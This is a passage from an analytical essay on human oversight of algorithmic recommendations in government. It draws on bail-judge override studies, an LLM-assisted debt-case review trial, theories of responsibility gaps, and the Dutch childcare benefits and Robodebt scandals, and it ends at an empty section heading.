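*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those whom it would have detained.

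To find out whether these overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. They held the share fixed because a judge who detains more people will usually see less misconduct among those she releases. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use outcomes under the more lenient judges to estimate what defendants detained by stricter judges would have done if released.

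On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. They seem to have differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a violent offence while on release. The two groups did not differ in experience, but the better judges were much less likely to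 have worked in law enforcement.

This evidence applies only partly to Parent A's caseworker. The system the judges used was not fully a black box, because they had training in how the scores worked and their report listed the factors. Their task was also narrower than hers, because the law required them to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, which the researchers could count. Nobody can count serious illnesses in this way without first deciding what "serious" means. But as with the judges, a person who departs from a recommendation may be adding noise, even if she is experienced and has information the system lacks.

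Other research on courts also gives little support to the idea that people simply obey algorithms. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies of risk assessment in bail, sentencing and parole, most of them American. It concludes that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, partly because judges override them so often. It also finds that most of the tools use older statistical methods, and identifies only one in use that relied on advanced machine learning. So even the large literature on judges contains little direct evidence on how officials treat recommendations they cannot understand.

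Judges' greater independence could explain much of the gap between their 18% override rate and the Polish clerks' 1%. A judge can usually disregard a risk score without asking a supervisor, and the bail judges could override for any reason, while the clerks had to worry about their supervisors.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Officials can also follow or override recommendations in the wrong cases. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call one such pattern *selective adherence*, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the group in question. Participants in their second experiment did this about equally with algorithmic and human advice. The civil servants in their third experiment did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had surveyed them shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm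 with discriminatory results, and suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, and civil servants may differ from the general public in other ways.

Selective adherence undermines the common hope that a human overseer will notice when a system treats a group unfairly. An official who shares the prejudice that the system learned from old decisions is least likely to question its recommendations where that prejudice makes them wrong. A black box may make this worse because it gives her no reasons to examine, so she has to judge the recommendation by whether it seems plausible to her.

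The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some were given a system that discriminated, and others were given one designed to be fair. Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, but participants' own biases still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

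The participants in this experiment were private-sector professionals, and an official has legal duties of equal treatment that a bank employee may think about less. But the result shows why officials must be able to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, as well as be willing to override them. As calculated in the previous section, an official who overturns right and wrong recommendations at the same rate lowers the accuracy of any system that is right more than half the time.

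### Whether oversight makes bad systems respectable

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Drawing on evidence of this kind, he argues that people are unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial systems. A government can answer objections to a system by promising that a human will check it, which in his view creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and suppliers escape accountability for the harm. Green would instead require agencies to show beforehand that the proposed oversight works.

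His first claim is too strong if it means that people cannot oversee algorithms at all. One bail judge in ten improved on the algorithm, and research on American child welfare has found that caseworkers' overrides can improve accuracy and reduce racial disparities. His second claim, that oversight makes a bad system seem more respectable than it is, requires only that authorities rarely check whether their own reviewers improve on the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues needed several years of court data and some new statistical methods to identify the judges who did.

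The strongest recent evidence that ordinary reviewers can use AI well comes from the same project as the Los Angeles audit. Worledge and colleagues used a large language model to build an assistant that checks each legal requirement in a debt case. It first extracts relevant passages and tables from the file. After a separate step confirms that they appear there, the model writes a recommendation with citations that the reviewer can open in the original document.

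The researchers tested the assistant with 66 law students, who trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with at most ten minutes per case. A randomly chosen half saw the assistant's recommendations. On average, these students got about five percentage points more of the requirements in a case right than the others did, and spent 26% less time per case. The table gives the share of correct answers.

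| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
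| Amount requested matches the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant did better than both unaided students and the assistant alone, though their advantage over the assistant was small and not statistically significant. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They also accepted some wrong recommendations on questions that unaided students had answered correctly, but they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice.

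With the assistant, students caught 94% of the cases in which the creditor had asked for too much, compared with 61% without it. But they also rejected sound requests slightly more often, and because such requests were far more common, overall accuracy (the last row of the table) barely changed. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to overcharge a debtor than to delay a creditor.

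Conditions were easier for reviewers in the trial than they would be in court, because they had ten minutes instead of four and a checklist that the court does not use in the same form. But they were new to the work, and an experienced attorney might catch more.

The students did not need to understand the language model. They only needed to check whether the payment date was on page 2 of the claim, the page the assistant cited. Worledge and colleagues chose citations over explanations of the model's reasoning because earlier studies had found that such explanations can increase reliance on wrong recommendations, whereas evidence that people can verify may reduce it. An authority can therefore usefully oversee a system that nobody can inspect, provided that the file contains enough evidence to settle the question.

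The file contains only part of the answer for Parent A. If an assistant cited the file, the caseworker could see that the child was in hospital four times this year and would not overlook two of the stays. But a citation cannot establish that four stays make an illness serious, so she would still have to make that judgement herself or accept one whose grounds she cannot check.

### What an override rate can show

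A low override rate does not by itself prove that officials are rubber-stamping recommendations, as critics often claim, or that the system works, as authorities sometimes claim. Suppose officials receive 1,000 recommendations and override ten. If those ten were the system's only errors, their oversight was perfect. If the system was wrong in 100 files, they corrected at most ten errors and missed at least 90. In general, if a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases and officials override a share *r*, they catch at most *r*/*e* of its errors. An override rate becomes informative when combined with an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong.

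Poland had no such estimate, but its national audit office found the profiling ineffective and liable to discriminate, and 80% of job centres said in the government's own evaluation that the system should change. These findings, and what clerks said about time and supervisors, make it hard to believe that clerks left 99% of the results unchanged because they agreed with them.

The override rate can also be compared with how often officials would disagree with the system if they decided first. In the invented example of the previous section, where the system was right 90% of the time and the official 80%, they disagreed in 26% of files. For two decision-makers with independent errors to disagree in only 1% of yes-or-no cases, both would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. Nobody is likely to be that reliable about serious illness. If Parent A's municipality reported an override rate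 of 1%, either its caseworkers would seldom be forming their own view and acting on it, or the system would have learned to make the same mistakes as they do. Relying on the system in the first way might still be a sensible policy if it has a better record than the caseworkers.

A higher override rate is not reassuring either. The good and bad bail judges overrode recommendations at similar rates, so the court could not have used those rates to decide which judges to trust.

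*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) used a standard machine-learning dataset to show that an official can significantly affect outcomes even when allowed to change only a limited number of recommendations. The effect depends largely on which recommendations the official overrides. If a caseworker overrides 20 of 1,000 recommendations, her override rate is only 2%. But if the system recommended "grant" in all 20 cases, and all 20 families belong to a minority with 100 of the 1,000 files, she has turned down a fifth of that minority against the system's advice. An authority would find this only by breaking the override rate down by group and by the direction of the change.

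The most direct evidence comes from seeing what officials do with recommendations that someone else knows are wrong. The Joint Research Centre's experiment and the Los Angeles trial both did this. Parent A's municipality could do the same on a small scale by mixing in test files in which the system had, for example, missed two hospital stays or refused a child only for lack of a diagnosis. Caseworkers who accepted these recommendations would clearly not be checking. But the municipality could plant only clear mistakes, because it would have no agreed answer for judging caseworkers' decisions on borderline illnesses.

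## How responsibility is divided among officials, managers and suppliers

Suppose Parent A's caseworker has six minutes for the file and no way of knowing that the system refuses almost every child without a diagnosis. A manager bought the system, a team leader set her workload, the supplier's developers trained the model on old decisions, and a tester approved it. If the caseworker is not to blame for applying an unlawful test, perhaps one of these people is.

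None of them decided Parent A's case, so their responsibility could only be indirect. A person is *indirectly responsible* for an outcome if their earlier fault led to it. For example, a driver who falls asleep and crashes is responsible because he set off exhausted. Baum and colleagues ask whether the indirect responsibility of buyers and developers could make a human in the loop unnecessary, and conclude that it often could not. Their argument is about fully automated decisions, but it also matters when an official signs a decision without being able to know what is wrong with it.

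### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for harm to which many people contributed. Baum and colleagues point out that this can mean that it is hard to find out who is responsible, or that nobody is. Even when somebody is responsible, a complicated organisation makes it easy for everyone to blame someone else. An inquiry with access to the documents can deal with concealment and confusion, but not with cases where nobody is responsible.

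Reasonable decisions by different people can combine to cause a harm for which no one is to blame. Suppose the municipality removed caseworkers' free-text notes from the training data to protect families' privacy. Without the notes, a diagnosis was the best sign of how ill a child was, so the model learned to rely on it. The tester checked that the system reproduced past decisions, as the contract required. Each step looks defensible, but together they produced a system that refuses children without a diagnosis.

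Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, add that public bodies now exchange far more data than they used to. An error may therefore build up from small contributions by several organisations, and a citizen may not know which one to approach.

Responsibility is sometimes easier to trace. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a personnel officer who uses software to rate applicants. Her managers have trained her badly, urge her to use the software in every case and leave her little time to work without it. With better training and more time, she would have assessed more applicants herself. Her managers therefore share responsibility for the results, even though her name is on the decisions.

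### Gaps without AI

According to Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, philosophers have claimed to find responsibility gaps in governments and companies as well as in new technologies. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, define the idea precisely enough to use in calculations. On their definition, an agent is responsible for a bad outcome if it happened and the agent could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. The responsibility gap is the set of combinations of actions that produce the bad outcome but leave no one responsible.

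In one example, two factories stand on a river where 15 kg of a pollutant will kill the fish. If factory A has 20 kg and factory B has 10 kg, and both dump it, only A is responsible, because only A could have saved the fish by holding back. If each has 10 kg and both dump it, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish. But if each has 20 kg and they act at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive. The fish die in three of the four possible combinations of choices, and nobody is responsible in any of those three.

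The gap shrinks if B acts second and knows what A did. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible. If A dumps, the fish die whatever B does, and again neither is responsible. But A could have avoided this by holding back, because B would then have been responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov say that A has *second-order responsibility*, meaning responsibility for nobody being responsible. They prove that if *n* agents each act once, in a known order and knowing the earlier choices, somebody is always responsible at some level no higher than *n*.

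Applied mechanically to the municipality, this definition would make the caseworker responsible for every wrongful refusal, because she acts last and could have granted the claim. But unlike factory B, which knows what dumping will do, she does not know that the refusal is wrong. If responsibility requires that knowledge, she is not responsible for the wrongful refusal, and the manager who bought a system that keeps her from knowing looks rather like factory A.

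Voting creates a different difficulty. Suppose three officials, without any software, consider whether Parent A meets the statutory conditions.

| | Illness serious and lasting | Care at home needed | Parent most suitable | Own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Second official | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Third official | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

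If the three officials vote on the outcome, they refuse the claim unanimously. No official could have changed the result by voting differently, so nobody is responsible under Jiang and Naumov's definition. If Parent A asks which condition the claim failed to meet, the panel has no collective answer. Each official thinks a different condition failed, so for each condition, a majority thinks the claim met it. If the officials vote on each condition separately, they grant the claim although all three think it should fail. Philosophers call this conflict between the two ways of voting a *discursive dilemma*.

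Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees studied decisions of this kind in 2018. As Jiang and Naumov explain, they used a less demanding test, under which a person can be responsible if she did not take the most effective action to prevent the outcome. By that test, the three officials who voted to refuse are responsible. But responsibility can also be *fragmented*, meaning roughly that different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Braham and van Hees proved that a procedure with neither gaps nor fragmentation must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the group's decision.

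The theorem covers only a particular kind of group decision, but it gives authorities a reason not to promise to eliminate gaps altogether. Giving one official sole power over a case would mean losing second opinions and specialist assessments, which authorities use because one person's judgement is often unreliable. Appointing an official who merely signs what a system recommends would not help, because she does not determine the decision in the way the theorem requires.

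### What the buyer and the supplier could have known

The comparison between the manager and factory A may also be unfair, because the factory knew it was dumping poison. Baum and colleagues give two reasons why the people behind a system may have a valid excuse.

The harm may have been unforeseeable. Even a well-tested system can go wrong when the features of a case combine in an unusual way. Bias is also hard to test for, because developers often lack data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, and it may not show in the overall figures. Suppose a tester checks 100 files of children with a diagnosis and 100 of children without one, and finds that the system gets 90 right in each group. Despite this equal accuracy, the system favours children with a diagnosis if the ten errors in that group are all wrongful grants and the ten in the other group are all wrongful refusals.

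The tester could have discovered this by counting the two kinds of error separately. What a supplier could have foreseen therefore depends partly on how thoroughly it tested, and a supplier that skipped an obvious check has no excuse. A supplier has a better excuse for an error that appears only in an unusual combination of circumstances, such as a rare illness and a recent move from another municipality.

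The other excuse is that the system was the best available. In the invented example of 1,000 files, the official was right in 800 and the system in 900, so a manager who lets the system decide halves the errors. But in 80 files the system is wrong where the official would have been right, so a sensible purchase may still cause some families to lose money. Baum and colleagues think people who choose the best possible system have done nothing wrong, but that it would still be desirable for someone to bear responsibility for its harmful decisions.

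### Whether using an unpredictable system is itself a fault

Philosophers who doubt that there is a responsibility gap reply that these excuses are too easy to make. The manager bought the system knowing that she could not predict how it would treat a particular family, so its unpredictability may be a reason to blame her rather than to excuse her.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, gives the example of an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict with any precision. She makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks, and she is clearly responsible when the vehicle injures bystanders. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can plausibly arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and he challenges those who believe in gaps to specify when one does arise. He also rejects the common worry that gaps would remove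 the incentive to take care, because careless people can still be blamed.

Königs sees little reason to worry about responsibility gaps, though he does not deny that they exist. Champagne objects in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that the idea of a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no sense. The dispute seems to be mainly about words, since Königs accepts that if gaps are problematic by definition, his claim is that there are none.

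Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea of a technology-based gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his reasoning. If we can trace responsibility for a harm to a human, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine cannot be responsible either, nobody is a fitting target of blame and it is a mistake to demand one. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, similarly argue that such harms are either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators, and that the real question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

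Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, also deny that the technology creates a gap, but their argument makes it difficult to call developers negligent. Negligence depends on foreseeable harm, and they argue that nobody can separate a neural network's foreseeable outputs from its unforeseeable ones. Training starts from random numbers and ends with one of possibly billions of models that are too complex to understand. They conclude that developers must be responsible for everything the network does or for nothing. They see no special gap only because they think human actions raise the same difficulty.

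Their dilemma depends on defining an event as foreseeable only if most people would think it highly probable. Negligence does not require harm to be that likely. Most drunk drivers probably get home safely, but they are still negligent. Similarly, a supplier that has measured an error rate of 10% can expect about 100 errors in 1,000 files, even though it doesn't know which families they will affect. It can be at fault for exposing all the families to that risk.

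The sceptics are right that unpredictability alone excuses nobody. If the municipality bought the system without testing it, or knew about the diagnosis problem and did nothing, somebody there is to blame. Blame is harder to assign when the municipality bought the system carefully and some wrongful refusals still follow. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare such harms to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some harms may be nobody's fault, but object that the comparison assumes we can set standards of reasonable care for AI in the same way as for bridges, which is far from settled.

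The manager may be clearly at fault for exposing families to a bad system, but that does not enable her to tell Parent A why this child's illness is not serious.

### Answers without reasons

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. He is concerned with answerability, not blame. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if she was not at fault. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over and kills a child through bad luck. The driver owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, and he cannot decently tell them that the death has nothing to do with him.

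According to Kiener, the engineers, testers and users who contribute to harm from AI are each answerable for it. Their number does not reduce what each of them must answer for, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be shared out. The practical challenge is how to deal with so many answerable people.

This is an attractive view of what the people behind Parent A's refusal owe the family, but Parent A might get honest answers from five people and still not learn the reasons for the refusal. The manager could explain why she chose the system, and the tester could describe his checks. These answers would explain their own conduct, but Parent A also wants to know why the illness does not count as serious. Kiener himself says answerability does not require a sophisticated explanation, and that a short acknowledgement or apology may sometimes be enough.

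Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four gaps, partly because they distinguish blame from explanation. Their "culpability" is accountability in the sense of blame, and their "moral accountability" is close to answerability.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise for Parent A |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the wrong | Nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented the wrongful refusal |
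| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to one another | The caseworker cannot explain the recommendation she followed |
| Public accountability | Public agents who can explain and justify their conduct to a court, a parliament or the public | The supplier's data analysts made the important choices, out of public view |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to fulfil it | The manager assumes that the supplier checked for bias, and the supplier assumes that the municipality will |

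Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace the public accountability gap partly to a change in who exercises discretion. As public bodies introduced digital systems, discretion moved from the officials who met citizens to the IT experts who turned legislation into software and the analysts who handled the data. These experts and analysts often work for private companies, and citizens seldom know who they are.

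The gap in active responsibility arises before anyone has been harmed. A manager may not realise that she has a duty to check for bias, or she may know but lack the training to do it or the courage to delay a launch. Blaming her afterwards might encourage the next manager to be more careful, but it will not help if that manager also thinks checking is somebody else's job.

### Trade secrets and the Houston teachers

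Sometimes an explanation exists but the person who needs it has no right to it. The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly by their estimated effect on pupils' test scores and used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. A private company, SAS, calculated these estimates with software called EVAAS. It treated the algorithms as trade secrets and would not reveal them even to the district. Several teachers and their union sued.

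In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court noted that the district neither checked teachers' scores nor paid anyone else to do so. The court also accepted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores from the information they had. The district had explained that to correct one teacher's score, it would have to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which might change everyone else's scores.

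The court let the teachers go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. It did not think SAS had to reveal its secrets, but said that if a public agency's use of a secret algorithm was incompatible with fair procedure, the agency should abandon the policy. The parties settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify.

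SAS presumably understood the statistical models in EVAAS, so the case is about secrecy rather than incomprehensible machine learning. The district owed the teachers an explanation but didn't have the information to give one, and SAS, which could have explained the calculations, had no duty to explain them to the teachers. Loi and Spielkamp argue that answerability exists "only formally, but not substantially" if the public can demand answers from an administrator but not from the developer.

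*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) divides accountability into three stages, in which an authority discloses information, explains or justifies what it did, and may then face consequences. The Houston teachers could not get past the first stage because they could not learn enough about their scores to know what to challenge. Parent A would have the same difficulty if the supplier refused to reveal which facts the system used. An authority that signs a contract allowing this refusal accepts in advance that it will be unable to answer some questions about its own decisions, and it is fair to ask its managers why it did so.

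### Moral crumple zones

When an automated system fails and nobody clearly deserves blame, people may still blame the nearest human, even if she had little control over the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person may similarly absorb blame and protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

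In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a safety operator sat behind the wheel. American accident investigators found that the operator had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and a failure to deal with the inattention that automation encourages. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged only the operator, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road, but Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly.

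For Baum and colleagues, one advantage of a human in the loop is that she is easy to identify as a candidate for responsibility. Elish's argument implies that this is dangerous, because the person who is easiest to identify may not be the one who could have prevented the harm. Baum and colleagues avoid the danger in principle by requiring that the human also have an explanation of the recommendation. If an authority requires a person's signature without giving her that explanation, it has someone to blame but has done little to make her responsible.

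In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them had made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both had erred, they blamed the machine less. This supports part of Elish's argument, though the study concerned drivers rather than officials, and participants blamed the machine more than the human when only the machine had erred.

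Overseers may see things differently. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than the other participants did, but they did not hold the drone's developer any more responsible. Faas and colleagues did not ask participants about the organisation that had put the overseer in that position. For Parent A's caseworker, that organisation would be the municipality, whose managers decided what she could see and how much time she had to look at it.

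## Who was held to account in the Dutch childcare benefits and Robodebt scandals

Comparing the Dutch childcare benefits scandal with Australia's Robodebt scandal gives some idea of how much opacity matters when people try to hold someone to account. In the Netherlands, a black-box system flagged childcare benefit claims as suspicious, and an official then reviewed them. Robodebt, a debt-collection scheme, used a simple rule, and its designers meant it to run mostly without officials.

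| | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| What went in | Several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen | Income that employers had reported to the tax office, and income that the person had declared |
| What came out | A risk score; the highest scores led to suspended payments and a review | A debt, unless the person could explain the difference |
| Who saw it | An official, who did not know what the score was based on | Often only the person who supposedly owed the money |
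| Who could have stopped it | The official in a single case; senior officials and ministers altogether | Tribunals in single cases; senior officials and ministers altogether |
| What followed for individuals | The cabinet resigned; prosecutors declined to investigate the tax authorities | Four serving officials received penalties; a watchdog found two retired officials corrupt but did not refer them for prosecution |

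### How a Dutch family became a fraud suspect

The Dutch state pays between a third and 96% of the cost of registered day care, depending on a family's income. The tax authorities pay this benefit in advance and calculate the final amount later, so a family may have to pay some of it back. In 2013, at a time of political alarm about benefit fraud, the authorities adopted a "risk classification model". Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses government documents and an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority to reconstruct how the model worked. It learned from past claims that the tax authorities had classed as correct or incorrect, and scored each new claim by adding up points for the risk factors that applied. Claims with low scores went through automatically, while those with the highest scores went to an official.

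Payments stopped as soon as the model selected a claim, so parents had already been harmed by the time an official became involved. The official could ask them for more evidence and label them as fraudsters, but had no information about why the claim's score was high. Parents who asked what they had got wrong, or which document was missing, often received no answer.

One risk factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this. A model that adds risk points for everyone who is not Dutch treats people differently by nationality, even if it ignores which country they come from.

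An official would have struggled to discover this from the files. Suppose that 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch families claim the benefit, and that one family in ten in each group has made a small mistake. The model sends 5% of the Dutch families and 20% of the others for review, and within each group it is no better than chance at finding mistakes. Officials review these 50 Dutch and 200 non-Dutch families and correctly find five mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second. Every finding is accurate, but the non-Dutch families were four times as likely to have a mistake found. An official might notice that four in five of her files came from non-Dutch families, but without knowing the risk factors, she could not tell whether citizenship itself was a reason they were selected.

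These invented figures also show how a system that learns from its own results can make the problem worse. Of the 25 mistakes officials found, 80% were in non-Dutch families' claims. If the model were trained on these results without adjusting for how many families officials checked in each group, it would score non-Dutch families even higher the next time.

### What the model did and what the law did

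Most of the financial damage came after the model had selected a family, and the authorities could have caused it without a model. If a parent had forgotten to sign the day-care contract or had paid her share of the cost late, the authorities could reclaim all the benefits they had already paid and stop all future payments. Poorer families owed more because they had received more. For day care costing €15,000, a missing signature could cost a family on the highest rate of benefit €14,400 and a family on the lowest rate about €5,000.

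Under another rule, as crude as anything in Robodebt, the authorities assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking if someone with the fraud label had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000 in total. They then refused to let the family repay in instalments. Both families in the example would have been over the €3,000 limit. The authorities used that limit only to get through thousands of requests faster. They also had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself, so they had a reason to reclaim money whether or not their suspicions were correct.

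Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, knowing that nationality was the criterion. Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

An official who reviewed a flagged claim and labelled the parent a fraudster over a missing signature could have known that people forget to sign things. Harsh rules and pressure from above may have reduced her blame for the label, but the model's opacity did not. She could not have known, however, that the claim had reached her partly because the parent was not Dutch. On discrimination, she resembled Herbert, the personnel manager who unknowingly followed a biased recommendation. But whoever made citizenship a risk factor knew that the model used it.

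It also seems that the authorities could have told her much of what she didn't know. People can understand a score that adds up points for listed factors, even if the points change as the system learns. The authorities could have shown her which factors had added most to the score.

### The Dutch cabinet's resignation

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal became public in 2018. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had done the families an unprecedented injustice, and the whole cabinet resigned the following month. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims and 19,000 of them had received compensation.

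When a cabinet resigns, it takes political responsibility, which ministers can bear for their departments' mistakes even if they are not personally to blame. In the Dutch case the political consequences were limited, as the prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed on as caretaker and formed another government in January 2022. Prosecutors announced in January 2021 that they would not open a criminal investigation into the tax authorities. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authorities €2.75 million for their use of nationality data, but the fine moved money from one part of the state to another and penalised no individual.

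In November 2020 the journalist Jesse Frederik described the Dutch childcare benefits affair in a headline as having tens of thousands of victims but no perpetrators. That was about right as a description of who had been punished by then, but some people were still at fault. People had decided to use citizenship as a risk factor and to treat a debt of €3,000 as evidence of bad intent. Four public advisory bodies had also warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble.

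### How Robodebt created debts

Australian law based benefits on a person's actual earnings in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, for a total of A$26,000. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully declares that she is earning nothing. If her employer reported the A$26,000 as income for the whole year, Robodebt divided it by 26 and treated her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight.

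Under a simplified benefit that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software would calculate that the state had overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the debt to A$6,435, even though she owed nothing.

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme describes how this process changed in its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Before Robodebt, a difference between the records could prompt an officer to look at the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask their employer for details. Officers did this in about 20,000 cases a year. After its full launch in September 2016, Robodebt sent out about 20,000 notices a week.

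People now had to disprove their debts, sometimes with payslips that were five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Only about 40% of people had made contact in trials in 2015, so the department could have predicted that many debts would result from people not responding. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme. The averaging rule takes one sentence to explain, but the debt notices did not explain it, so the people who had to pay did not know how their debts had been calculated.

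The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, adds that officers had long averaged people's income themselves as a last resort, when they could not find better evidence. Two of the officials who developed Robodebt honestly believed that it was no different in principle. But an officer would normally have looked for better evidence first, for example by asking the employer. When the department removed the officer from the process, it also removed the phone call that could have shown that the woman in the example had stopped work in December. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* quotes the royal commission's conclusion that removing human intervention "was a key factor in the harm it did".

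### What people knew about Robodebt

Because the rule was simple, people saw what was wrong with it early. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that included the department's view that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to cabinet a month later did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed. The cabinet's expenditure committee approved it.

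By the end of 2016, newspapers were reporting many debts that were demonstrably wrong. Several members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals held that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The Department of Human Services corrected those cases but kept using the method. It did not refer the decisions for a possible appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish them, other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of learning about them.

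The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into Robodebt in 2017. Officials gave him misleading explanations, and he reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the legal requirements. Ministers and officials then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Ben Green fears that human oversight of algorithms will have a similar effect, though here the overseer was an institution and the rule was easy to understand.

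In 2018 an outside law firm wrote in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody acted on it. The government did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised against it and two people had challenged their debts in the Federal Court. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts.

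### Who was sanctioned in Australia

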